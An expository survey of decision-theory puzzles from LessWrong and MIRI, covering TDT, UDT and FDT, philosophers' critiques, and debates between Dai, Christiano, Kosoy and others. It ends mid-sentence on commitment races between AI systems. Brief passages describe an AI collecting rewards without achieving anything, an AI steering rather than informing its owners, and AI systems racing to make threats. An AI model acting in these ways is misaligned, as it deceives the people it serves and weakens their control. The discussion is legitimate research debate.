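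Muehlhauser was sure that his list left out many problems he had forgotten and many he was unaware of, and he thought he had probably stated all of the listed ones poorly. He also wondered which questions people couldn't state because they lacked some insight, and which because the questions were hopelessly confused. A commenter soon pointed out that the guide gave the five-and-ten problem as an example of a bug in TDT but linked to Drescher's description of a different problem.

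So an optimist could accept that there were hidden problems but differ over what to do about them. In a conversation in October 2013 (MIRI, 2014), Yudkowsky described his strategy as gathering people who could "plot all the theoretical problems between here and there", and finding the money to pay them. Muehlhauser thought some of what they needed to know would come only from trying to build a Friendly AI, not "from a philosopher's chair". If he was right, nobody could have listed all the problems in advance, but researchers would find more of them as they worked.

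Yudkowsky was talking to Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities, and the AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, and neither he nor Amodei was convinced that designers had to build in safety from the start. Yudkowsky was willing to use some parts that nobody fully understood, such as a good vision system, inside a Friendly AI. He worried much more about any part that chose how the AI would rewrite itself, because an error there could permanently change the AI's purpose. He thought testing couldn't rule out such an error. If 1,000 items drawn at random from a barrel all work, the next one from that barrel very likely will too, but tests of an AI don't give the same assurance about how it will behave after it has become far more intelligent.

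By 2014 the institute had a formal research program. It kept several questions that forum members had met while working on the puzzles:

| What forum members had run into | Task in the 2011 guide | Topic in the 2014 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| An agent must suppose that it does something it won't do | Work the bugs out of TDT | Reasoning about what a program would have done |
| An agent needs probabilities for mathematical facts it hasn't proved | Find the ideal way to handle logical uncertainty | Assigning probabilities to logical sentences |
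| An agent may want to replace its own decision rule | Develop a reflective decision theory | How an agent can trust a smarter successor |
| The universal prior leaves out some possible worlds | Find an ideal prior | Learning by an agent that is part of the world it studies |
| Human preferences aren't about programs | Keep an AI's goals stable when its picture of the world changes | Finding the things a goal refers to inside a model of the world |

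In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) chose problems that they could make progress on right away and that few others were working on. The problems also had to matter for making an AI safe in particular, and be hard to hand over safely to an AI. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that people might leave some of the remaining work to trustworthy early AI systems. Yudkowsky was openly skeptical of asking an AI to settle philosophical questions that its makers couldn't answer.

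Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory because they did not think tests were enough. They cited an experiment in which a search algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Its design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features of the board that seemed relevant. An AI more capable than its designers could surprise them in the same way, with much worse results.

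The institute's model for a good theory was computer chess. In an 1836 essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. He reasoned that each step in algebra follows necessarily from the one before, but no particular move in chess follows from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how an ideal machine could find the best move by tracing every possible sequence of moves and replies and working backwards from the ends. No computer can search every sequence, but programmers know from this description what their practical shortcuts should approximate.

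The example supports Yudkowsky's view of confusion. Poe's argument was sophisticated for its time, but it failed once someone had the right concept, which takes only a few sentences to explain. Chess was easier in one respect, though, because everyone already agreed on what counts as winning, while philosophers who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree partly about what counts as winning.

### What decision theory was needed for

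Soares and Fallenstein asked what makes an action the best available to an agent, given a description of the agent, its surroundings and its preferences. Answering that requires settling LessWrong's old question of what would have happened if a deterministic agent had acted differently.

The Singularity Institute used two copies of an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma to show how hard it is to determine what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. If one copy had cooperated, the other would have too. But it is unclear whether this still holds if the other agent runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or makes the same choice only 98% of the time. The institute expected real AI systems to face such questions whenever others acted on good but imperfect predictions of their behavior.

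The Singularity Institute's researchers did not think that a lack of answers would stop anyone from building a very capable AI. Causal reasoning seemed to them powerful enough for that, even though it fails in the copies' dilemma. But an AI that used it could "systematically act in undesirable ways", even if its goals were good. They were optimistic about finding a better decision theory, partly because of work published that year on programs that can read each other's code. Some of these programs cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma when they can prove certain things about their opponent, and they do so without becoming exploitable.

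Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, later gave a different main reason for the research, which was that causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) had revealed gaps in people's understanding of decisions. He said the main worry had never been that someone would mistakenly build CDT into an AI. He compared designing an AI despite the gaps to building a machine that reasons about probabilities before anyone has worked out probability theory. Trial and error might succeed, since evolution produced human beings that way, but the engineers would be unable to predict which designs were promising or to find the root cause of a fault. Soares similarly said that most of the work of building a rocket looks nothing like discovering the law of gravity, but that it goes much better if the engineers know the law.

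Bensinger's account slightly oversimplifies the motive, since Soares and Fallenstein did worry about how an AI would behave if it used the wrong kind of reasoning. In a 2018 discussion, Yudkowsky thought CDT might be adequate for a limited first system, but not for an ambitious one that would act on behalf of humanity. Even for the limited system, he wanted its designers to understand a better theory than the one they used. He would trust a programmer who chose a simple sorting method after understanding a more complex one, but not one who chose it because it was the best they could grasp.

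Bensinger's claim that designers should understand what they are building is harder to refute than the worry about installing CDT. A critic can answer that worry by saying that nobody will build an AI by typing in a decision theory, but this reply doesn't refute Bensinger's claim. However, his version makes it harder to say what the research has to achieve. Engineers can use probability theory because it is largely finished, and the benefits Bensinger described depend on decision theory reaching a similar state.

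The institute's researchers haven't solved the problems so far, but they did develop logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. According to one forum member, it doesn't work very well with UDT. An agent using UDT chooses its policy from its prior, which must already contain everything it might later learn. Logical induction starts with very uninformed beliefs and gradually adds structure to them, so the early beliefs are a poor basis for choosing a policy. Another member, looking back after about 15 years, still thought the early institute would have been right to invest in decision theory in case the problem was fairly straightforward, but said that so far it had not turned out to be.

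### The dispute of 2025

In 2025, Dai argued that Yudkowsky had left AI safety with bad habits that persisted long after interest in the puzzles had faded. In Dai's account, people had come to treat metaethics as solved and decision theory as the most important open philosophical problem. They also believed that academic philosophers were not very good at their jobs, that philosophical problems weren't so hard, and that AI safety researchers could solve the necessary ones along the way.

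Dai agreed that academic philosophy had various faults, but he thought the problems were hard. If the world had few competent philosophers, he thought, that was another sign that it wasn't ready for very capable AI, and it didn't excuse researchers for relying on their own philosophical opinions. He compared AI companies to a firm trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. The only professional philosopher he knew of at an AI company was Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic.

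He also partly blamed himself, thinking he might not have argued hard enough against these attitudes because he benefited from them. They made his existing interest in decision theory look centrally important and gave him a community that took his ideas seriously.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI safety, strongly disagreed. She thought academic philosophers had lacked the right tools, not that they were unusually bad at their jobs. In her view, theoretical computer science, and the theory of AI in particular, can restate philosophical problems in a form that people can solve. She also objected to ranking decision theory against metaethics. She thought it makes little sense to study an agent's values without asking what role they play in its mind, or its decisions without asking what purpose they serve, so she wanted one theory of agents that covers both.

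Kosoy warned against two opposite mistakes. One is to accept any excuse for ignoring a real puzzle, such as Newcomb's problem. The other is to be so skeptical that no idea can survive, since every useful idea is incomplete at first. UDT, for example, was incomplete when Dai posted it, and if he had waited until he could justify every part, other members could not have helped him develop it.

She also offered a more careful version of the claim that the answers are short, in which simple questions should have simple answers but not every question about values is simple. Asking what human beings want is like asking for the shape of Africa, because the answer depends on the details of one complicated thing. Asking what it means for anything to have preferences is more like asking how continents form. Kosoy expected only the second question to have a fairly simple answer. On this view, much of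 decision theory could still fit on a page, but an AI's goals would take more space.

One critic thought that restating the problems in this way would remove everything that made people care about them and turn the solutions into formal exercises. He said that choosing a formalism amounts to redefining the problem so that the formalism's solution is the right one. The forum's puzzles give some support to both views. Writing UDT as an algorithm exposed the mistake about numbered copies, and the repair gave the copies the prize that everyone agreed they should win. But in counterfactual mugging, someone who thinks the agent should refuse to pay will see UDT's advice to pay as a fault in the theory.

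Even if computer science makes the problems tractable, researchers may not have enough time. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai accused early AI safety researchers of neglecting the possibility that they could not solve their technical and philosophical problems without a long pause in AI development. He thought some risks might take decades to reduce to an acceptable level. For example, treating AI systems well may depend on understanding consciousness, a notoriously hard problem.

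Kosoy supported efforts to ban dangerous AI, but she still wanted researchers to develop a safe one as fast as they could. She argued that even if governance went about as well as possible, it would only provide more time, and the final solution would have to come from technical research.

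## The view that the puzzles were already known or are not about rational choice

Many academic philosophers doubt that LessWrong members exposed real gaps in the theory of rational choice. Philosophers had been discussing some of the cases for decades before the forum existed, and some think the standard theories handle those cases correctly. Yudkowsky and Dai both thought the gaps were real, though they disagreed about how hard the remaining problems were.

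### What philosophers and economists already had

Someone who calls a puzzle unanticipated may mean that nobody had described the case, that nobody had connected it with AI, or that nobody had noticed the difficulty behind it. The absent-minded driver, for example, had been published twelve years before Dai discussed it, but the economists who invented it weren't designing an AI. Newcomb's problem had by then been in print for forty years.

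The hitchhiker puzzle comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit held that it could be rational for the stranded man to make himself into someone who would pay, but that paying would still be irrational.

Two years later, in *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view. He compared people who cheat whenever it benefits them with "constrained maximizers", who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return. People can partly read one another's characters, so constrained maximizers get more chances to cooperate. Gauthier argued that it is rational both to have this disposition and to act on it, even when cheating would benefit them more. So by 1986 philosophers already had both answers that forum members would argue over in 2009.

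Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, complained in *On Functional Decision Theory* that they mentioned neither Gauthier nor Justin Fisher, whose "disposition-based" theory is also close to theirs. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, Schmied (2026) points to a theory that is closer still, Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have bound itself to do. Meacham's paper came out in 2010, a year after Nesov posted counterfactual mugging, so it is a parallel discovery rather than a precursor.

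Forum members also reinvented some computer science. In *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”* (2012), Slepnev reported coming across academic papers about programs that read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Moshe Tennenholtz had published the idea in 2004, and *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) traces it to Howard's 1988 work. In the simplest version, a program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and no other program can take advantage of them.

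Slepnev and, at his request, the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire had searched for such papers earlier, but neither had used the right keywords. Slepnev wrote that the episode gave him a "mini-crisis of faith" and a new appreciation of academia. He still found no precursor for programs that each cooperate after proving that the other will, a method that can work even when their code differs. He also found none for the formal models of updateless decision theory (UDT), though he warned that he might have missed something.

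The connection with AI also predates the forum for at least one item on Dai's 2012 list. In *Re: decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) discussed AI researcher Marcus Hutter's design for an agent that maximizes the rewards its environment sends it. Dai pointed out that whatever hands out the rewards would have to be as intelligent as the agent, or the agent could find ways to collect rewards without achieving anything, as drug abusers do. He wanted the agent's goals to be about the state of the world, including parts it would never observe, and expected this to be very difficult to formalize.

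| Topic on the forum | Earlier work | What seems to have been new |
|---|---|---|
| Taking one box, paying the driver | Nozick (1969), Parfit (1984) | Asking what decision rule a programmer should write |
| Judging an act by the disposition behind it | Gauthier (1986) | Extending the idea to an agent that has already seen the coin land |
| The absent-minded driver | Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) | A general theory that covers this case and the others |
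| Programs that read each other's code | Howard (1988), Tennenholtz (2004) | Cooperation by proof between programs with different code |
| Counterfactual mugging | None that members cited | The case itself |
| Spurious proofs, agent simulates predictor | None that members found | The cases and the difficulty |

Forum members can also take credit for treating these subjects together. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai recalled that UDT had looked like a clear advance early on because it seemed to solve several problems at once.

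So the most famous puzzles were not surprises to specialists. The faults in the replacement theories are better candidates for unanticipated problems, since some of them could hardly have come up before anyone had written those theories down. But a published problem can still be a hidden problem in a particular AI design, because its designers may never have heard of it. Slepnev and LaVictoire were looking for the right literature and missed it. A commenter on Slepnev's post suspected that every insight needed for human-level AI might already be in print, but that nobody had put them together.

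### Rational acts and useful dispositions

Schwarz's main objection would apply regardless of who discovered what. He wrote that decision theorists have long accepted that a person can be better off irrational. Suppose a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep a secret that would ruin a man. Nobody else will learn how the man responds, and he will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think he should refuse, because blackmailers who are good at predicting people rarely bother those who would refuse. Schwarz asked, "How is that even relevant?" The man has already received the threat, so he can no longer choose to avoid it.

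Forum members answered that agents who refuse to pay do better. Schwarz replied that this depends on the comparison. Among people who have received a threat, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse are ruined. Over a lifetime, though, those who refuse may do better because they receive fewer threats. One commenter argued that the cases in which refusing turns out badly are improbable by stipulation. Schwarz agreed that selfish agents who refuse often do better on average, but he thought a better test was how well a theory does across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He admitted that neither side could prove its judgment from neutral premises.

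In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) distinguished a standard that defines the right act from a procedure that an agent would do well to follow. He compared this to chess, where whoever gives checkmate wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will probably lose. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) are proposed standards for acts. As MacAskill read them, Yudkowsky and Soares were mostly asking which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over its lifetime, so he found it odd that they presented functional decision theory as a rival to CDT and EDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) says more bluntly that decision theories are about which decisions are wise and have nothing to do with how to program an AI.

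This distinction lets causal theorists recommend committing to one box in advance without thinking it rational to take only one. In Schwarz's view, someone who commits herself before the prediction turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan, so when the boxes arrive she no longer makes a decision that a theory of rational choice could assess.

If this view is right, one premise of Dai's argument is doubtful. Expected utility maximization and Bayesian updating could be a correct and complete account of rational choice even if an agent that followed them would sometimes wish it had been built differently. Counterfactual mugging would show only that rational agents can be unlucky in the offers they face. The objection doesn't apply to the five-and-ten problem, because an agent that takes $5 when it could have had $10 has done badly by anyone's standard.

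Philosophers disagree about where to draw this line. *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, by Andreou, examines several arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan that conflicts with her present preferences, so Gauthier's position is still under debate. Weatherson argues in *The End of Decision Theory* that the purpose of decision theory is to explain real behavior by describing idealized deciders, not to tell anyone how to decide. He thinks people shouldn't try to imitate these deciders. An AI designer who accepted his view would have to look for a decision rule elsewhere.

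### MacAskill's bomb and foreign calculator

Schwarz and MacAskill criticized functional decision theory (FDT), a later relative of timeless decision theory (TDT) and UDT. An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision function that would have the best results, taking into account every place where something computes that function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

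MacAskill's most vivid objection is a case he named Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb, which she can see, and taking that box means burning slowly to death. The right one is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her, predicted that she would take the right box, and therefore put the bomb in the left one. If it had predicted that she would take the left box, it would have put no bomb there. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice will not influence anyone's later behavior.

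Under FDT she should take the left box and burn. MacAskill thought any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. CDT and EDT both satisfy it here, since under either theory she should pay the $100.

FDT's defenders assess the choice from before the prediction is made. At that point, someone disposed to take the left box has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of dying, while someone disposed to take the right box is sure to lose $100. Being disposed to take the left box is therefore better for anyone who doesn't value their life at more than $10²⁶. The AI researcher Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, argued that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some reliable way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across all the situations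 this process can produce. In Bomb, it almost always produces an empty left box for agents who would take it.

MacAskill thought that judging choices by earlier beliefs gave absurd results even in ordinary cases. Suppose someone expected to like avocado sandwiches more than hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. By her earlier beliefs, avocado is the better choice. Demski answered that she should use those beliefs to choose a policy. The best policy is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer, so she chooses hummus. His answer works for sandwiches, where the best policy and the best act lead to the same choice. In Bomb they conflict, and MacAskill and Demski disagree about which to follow.

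Another commenter noticed that MacAskill hadn't said what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left box, she would have taken it, so the bomb is there only because the predictor made a mistake. UDT then agrees that the real agent should take the right box. If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, the real agent can't tell which of them she is, and UDT requires her to weigh the interests of both. A person who cares only about herself has some reason to object to that. The commenter thought this was a problem for a theory of human choice but not for a theory about AI, since designers have no reason to give an AI such selfish values.

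MacAskill's other major objection is that it may be impossible to say which things compute the same function as the agent. He imagined a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm, but if they use it in the usual way, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign. MacAskill denied that there is any further fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator is running.

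The same ambiguity would apply to a predictor that simulates the agent. Under one reading of its symbols, it runs her algorithm, so under FDT she should take one box. Under another reading, it doesn't, and she should take both. But with a looser standard for matching algorithms, some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's reasoning, and she would then have to treat the economy as depending on her choice. Levinstein and Soares accept that a full statement of FDT needs a theory of when algorithms are similar and a theory of what would follow if an algorithm had given a different output. Demski thought other decision theories would have related problems if the agent is a computer program that can prove things about its own actions.

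*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to manage without a definition of "the same algorithm". Its agent makes a decision in four steps:

1. It works out what it would do under CDT and how much utility it would expect.
2. It looks for processes in the world that seem to match its own decision process, allowing for differences in labels. It can compare code, for example, or test both processes on many inputs.
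3. It works out how much it could gain by acting on each match, taking into account the probability that the match is real.
4. It acts on the most profitable match, or follows CDT if no match would improve the result.

The two calculators match once the agent allows for the reversed signs. The agent takes one box if the predictor simulates it, but takes both if the predictor has only noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. If it can tell whether it is inside the simulation, it takes one box there and both boxes in reality. This is a sensible answer to the calculator example, because the agent needs only the matches it can find and use. But finding them can be arbitrarily hard, and an agent that assumed it would always find them could run into contradictions like those behind the five-and-ten problem.

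### Choosing a program to install

Even if the philosophers are right about rationality, an AI's designer still has to choose a program. Some of the work connected with the forum was about this choice from the start. Armstrong developed a related theory for agents that may have copies. He made only the practical claim that following it brings certain gains, not that it was the ideal theory of rational choice.

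The philosophers hold that the designer can use CDT to make this choice too, by installing whichever program will cause the best results. MacAskill proposed a general version, "Global CDT", which judges acts, characters and rules by their expected effects. It can imply that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the right character to have is that of someone who cooperates.

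For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each get 5 years in prison if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. For a clone who cares about both prison terms equally, the total is 2 years if both stay silent and 10 years otherwise. Staying silent can never increase the total and may reduce it, so she has a causal reason to do it. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to surrender has a reason not to pay a blackmailer. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

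This solution is attractive for people, who already have some concern for others and some pride. It is riskier for an AI, since a designer who adds pride to protect it from blackmail also changes the AI's preferences in every other situation. MacAskill wrote that the best procedure to code into an AI would be "far messier" than any of the three theories, and would depend on facts about the world and on the agent's computing power. The two critics agree that FDT isn't a good theory of rational choice, but they don't offer designers a common alternative.

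CDT also gives different advice before and after a predictor has inspected the agent's code. Forum members use the name "son of CDT" for the program that a CDT agent would choose for itself. This program takes account of predictions that others base on its code after the change, but treats earlier predictions as fixed. Causal theorists consider this correct because nobody can influence a prediction that has already been made, though the cutoff date looks arbitrary to FDT's supporters.

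Designers would not always choose FDT either. Schwarz described a man who is sure that having a child would make him miserable, but who would rather exist in misery than not exist. He thinks his father faced the same choice and used FDT. Under FDT the man should have a child, because if FDT had recommended against it, his father might not have had him. A designer who wanted the man to be happy would not give him this rule, since the father has already made his choice.

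The designer's problem gets harder when other designers are making the same choice. When two self-driving cars meet on a narrow road, the one that gives way loses a few seconds, but if neither does, they crash. A program that never gives way does very well against one that detects this and adapts. If both designers reason like this, both install a program that never gives way, and the cars crash. Each designer could calculate the best program to install if she knew what the other would do, but that doesn't settle which car should give way. *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, by Conitzer and Oesterheld, proposes a research agenda on such interactions because advanced AI systems differ in important ways from the agents that game theorists traditionally study. For designers who have to deal with one another, which program is best to install is an engineering question without a known answer.

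### Cooperating with one's past self

In July 2026 Schmied proposed that FDT's supporters describe their subject as commitment theory, which would let them keep the forum's recommendations while accepting the philosophers' use of the word "rational". A person makes a single open-ended commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. From then on, she refuses to pay the blackmailer and pays the driver, out of something like loyalty to her past self. In a variant of Bomb, she takes the box with the bomb because her past self would have accepted a tiny risk of death to avoid an almost certain cost. She needn't believe that this is rational or that she is changing the past.

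Schmied thought this open-ended commitment went further than MacAskill's Global CDT because it covers offers that the agent never anticipated. Someone who has never imagined an offer like counterfactual mugging may not have formed any disposition about it. Under Global CDT, once she learns how the coin landed, she no longer counts the other result, even when judging her dispositions by their expected effects.

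Yudkowsky objected that a CDT agent that makes such a commitment becomes a "son of CDT" agent, not an FDT agent. Schmied answered that the difference hardly matters for humans, because nobody predicted their behavior in enough detail before they made the commitment. It may matter more for an AI, since anyone with a copy of an earlier version can run it and study what it does.

Dai wanted to keep the word "rational" because he thought that what is rational is a central part of what an agent should do. He saw no reason to accept that "we should force our future selves to be irrational" before people had ruled out the simpler view that an agent should always act rationally. Schmied replied that he meant the new description mainly for talking to skeptics. He did not think it worked in the end, because anyone justifying taking the box with the bomb has to address questions about alternate realities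 and about whether a person is identical to an algorithm.

The new name also doesn't specify how far back the past self should be. One commenter pointed out that this could change what an agent values. An agent that sets aside only yesterday's news still knows a great deal about its world, but one that sets aside nearly everything it has learned may have no reason to think that other agents share its values, and might then give more weight to theirs.

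## The view that AI builders can leave the puzzles unsolved

Some people accept that the puzzles reveal real gaps in decision theory but reject Yudkowsky's view that a good outcome depends on filling them before anyone builds a very capable AI. Unlike MacAskill and Schwarz, they need not defend the standard theories. Forum members were already arguing in 2010 about whether the gaps had to be filled first.

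### Why decision theory?

In *Friendly AI research and taskification* (2010), a forum member asked whether anyone had broken the problem of Friendly AI into tasks concrete enough to start on. He could not see how a researcher would begin to make an AI recognize human beings as special. He warned that people remember the hard problems that someone solved and forget the rest. For example, mathematicians still don't know whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers (numbers, such as 6, equal to the sum of their smaller divisors), a question inspired by the ancient Greeks.

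Yudkowsky answered that the first item on his list was a reflective decision theory, which covers an agent changing the part of itself that makes the changes. Nesov gave a fuller plan, in which researchers would first work out what information defines a decision problem, then how to extract that information from human beings, and finally how to build an efficient algorithm that keeps solving the human decision problem.

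The critic could imagine work on decision theory leading to a Friendly AI, but he thought the same was true of any basic research. Solid-state physics might produce cheap technologies that calm political unrest, so that armies take more care with AI and people have more time to find a better approach. He asked why decision theory should come before physics. He also expected academics to take up the subject without encouragement if it began to look tractable. Another commenter thought existing decision theory was good enough to automate 99% of jobs, if people knew how to implement it.

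Someone objected that in 1939 nobody knew how to build an atomic bomb either. The critic looked into this and found that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed hopes of practical atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. He then gave less weight to experts who say a technology is far off, but he still saw no research program for Friendly AI that looked likely to work.

In the same thread, one member had stopped worrying about self-modification because he now thought of an AI as choosing a single action, and he expected this to keep its goals stable more or less automatically. Yudkowsky replied that the member was sweeping under the carpet an issue he admitted he didn't understand, and hoping the AI would handle it. Anyone who wants to leave the puzzles unsolved has to answer this complaint, and Paul Christiano offered an answer three years later.

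### Christiano's argument

In August 2013 Dai was pressing MIRI on how an AI team could ever be sure of its philosophical solutions. Christiano thought the team might not need them. His argument had four steps:

1. People can usually reach a goal by many routes. Anyone who says that all of them pass through one hard problem needs a strong reason, and a lot of things have turned out to be possible.
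2. An AI can serve people well without having the final answers. Its builders can aim for a system that pursues what people would have pursued if they had thought for longer, or one that leaves its owners in control so that they can keep thinking and choose again later.
3. Whether an AI does this is mostly an empirical question, although a hard one to test. It comes down to whether people would agree, after more thought, that the AI had basically followed their wishes. Philosophers have not spent centuries stuck on questions of that kind.
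4. Nobody had named a philosophical problem that people must solve before human-level AI arrives. Christiano asked Dai for his strongest example.

He agreed that a better grasp of metaethics, anthropic reasoning, logical uncertainty and decision theory would help, but thought it unlikely that all of this had to come first. He thought Dai and Yudkowsky both considered the problems nearly hopeless for everyone except possibly Yudkowsky, and he did not understand why either was so confident.

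In a later discussion with Dai, Christiano applied the argument to what he called act-based agents, which choose each action according to what their users would want or approve of. If Omega asked such an agent for $100, it could ask its user whether to pay. The user might give a poor answer, but the builders would not have made that answer permanent.

Christiano accepted that philosophical mistakes would eventually do serious harm. His best guess, which he called pretty wild, was that people would do the equivalent of many centuries of thinking at humanity's present rate before they really needed to get any of these questions right. Dai suggested that mistakes were already doing such harm, since countries may have built large nuclear arsenals partly because they were wrong about how much to care about distant strangers and future people. Christiano thought that better philosophy would lower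 the risk of nuclear war only very slightly, and that more peace and stability would do far more.

### Open Philanthropy's estimate

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar view of MIRI's research. He was judging the part that MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which included decision theory and logical uncertainty. He did not dispute the puzzles, and agreed with most or all of MIRI's complaints about causal decision theory and Solomonoff induction. He also thought that MIRI's work was a very significant step forward for philosophical decision theory. But he doubted that it would help anyone build a safe AI:

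| Claim | Dewey's probability |
|---|---|
| The research will apply to early advanced AI systems | About 25% |
| If it matured, and people did little other safety research, it would significantly help them build safe AI | About 20% |
| Other research, especially on teaching AI to reason from human examples and feedback, is more promising | About 75% |
| If it matured, it would significantly help, allowing for that other research | About 10% |

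Dewey found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict or fix a fault in a working AI system. Open Philanthropy also asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers. Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work.

Dewey understood the best case for the research to be about hidden problems, although he didn't use that term. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will probably make many mistakes, some of which could be catastrophic. Dewey thought this worry counted against a formal approach, which relies on researchers to notice and solve every critical problem before they build the system. An AI that learns from people also picks up their rules of thumb and sanity checks, including ones nobody has written down. If that were not enough, he thought, some of the unknown problems would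 probably show up as failures in earlier, weaker systems.

Dewey quoted Christiano, who pictured the right behavior at the bottom of a massive crater of behaviors that are good enough. An AI that starts anywhere in the crater will ask people what they want and avoid manipulating them, and so will reach the right behavior. This directly challenges the calculation in which a design relies on 20 philosophical answers and is probably wrong about at least one, because one wrong answer need not matter if the design keeps correcting itself.

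Nate Soares replied for MIRI that a small early choice can be hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes more than four decades later. Engineers found the fault by using C, as Dewey would expect, but by then so much software depended on the choice that they could not simply reverse it, which supports Soares's point.

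Dewey still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of the research, because few others would fund it and a 10% chance was worth having. He expected the research to be more useful if advanced AI differed greatly from the machine learning of the time.

### Dai's replies

Dai told Christiano in 2013 that he could not name a problem that everyone had to solve first, because the problems depended on the AI's design. He thought there were many possible designs, each with hard philosophical problems of its own.

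This is a fair answer, since every design could contain an unsolved philosophical problem without all designs sharing the same one. But Dai needs other support for a claim about every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. Christiano asked whether Dai was generalizing from the few approaches that people could then imagine in detail. Dai's evidence was mostly philosophy's poor record, which shows that such problems are hard to solve but not that every design contains one.

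He did point out that it is unclear what it means for people to "remain in control," as Christiano's own proposal requires, when an AI will inevitably influence which options they have and what they choose. Christiano answered that people can often achieve something without being able to define it. That is true of driving a car, where everyone can tell when the driver has lost control. But if an AI advises its owners on nearly everything, they might not be able to tell whether it is informing them or steering them.

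Dai's other main reply was that competition would leave careful people further behind with each advance in AI. While they worked out how to stay in control of each new kind of AI, others would deploy it at once, either because they cared mostly about the short term or because they thought their values were simple enough to hand over. Dai thought that only a singleton, a single authority able to control such technology everywhere, could prevent this.

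Christiano hoped that oversight would reduce efficiency very little, perhaps by less than 1%. The size of the reduction matters a lot. Suppose a careful group and a careless one start with equal wealth, and the careless group's wealth doubles ten times. If caution slows the careful group's growth by 1%, its wealth doubles 9.9 times and it ends up with 48% of the total. If caution slows its growth by 10%, it ends up with a third, and if caution halves its growth rate, it ends up with 3%.

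If Dai is right about competition, an AI that keeps stopping to consult people may lose to one that doesn't. That would be a reason to want an AI that can do philosophy well by itself, but it doesn't mean builders have to solve counterfactual mugging first. Dai did want such an AI, though he considered it a long shot.

By the time he wrote "The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty" in 2019, Dai had accepted part of Christiano's case. He still thought that a good long-run future requires right answers to many hard philosophical questions. But he had listed three ways to reach those answers in 2013, and now he added two more. People might agree to halt technological progress after building AI but before colonizing space, and then spend thousands or even millions of years on philosophy. Or AI systems might obey their users, and enough of those users might care about philosophy to protect a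 fair share of the universe until they had answers. This made him slightly more optimistic, but he thought that competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses made it likely that something would go wrong.

Under this version, people need the answers before anyone makes an irreversible decision that depends on them, but not necessarily before they build the AI. Dai and Christiano therefore disagree largely about how soon such decisions will come.

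### Commitment races

An agent may have to make one of these decisions soon after meeting another agent, or even before. When two cars meet on a narrow road, a driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver must then give way or crash. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that AI systems could race to commit first.

His argument applies to agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the victim to give in. Unless it worries about its reputation, it will also give in to a credible threat, because resisting would only make things worse. It therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other agent has committed to. Thinking longer would help it choose a better commitment, but in the meantime it might learn something that leaves it no choice but to give in.

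Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes the problem more pressing. An agent that adopts it in effect makes many commitments at once, based on whatever it believes at the time. The theory doesn't specify how much an agent should think before it stops letting new information change its policy.

Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely, but have different ideas of what bullying is. Suppose they must divide 100 units of some resource and will get nothing if they fail to agree. Each values every unit equally, except that the second has no use for more than 50. Two well-known rules from bargaining theory give different answers:

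- The Nash solution makes the product of the two gains as large as possible, which gives each AI 50 units.
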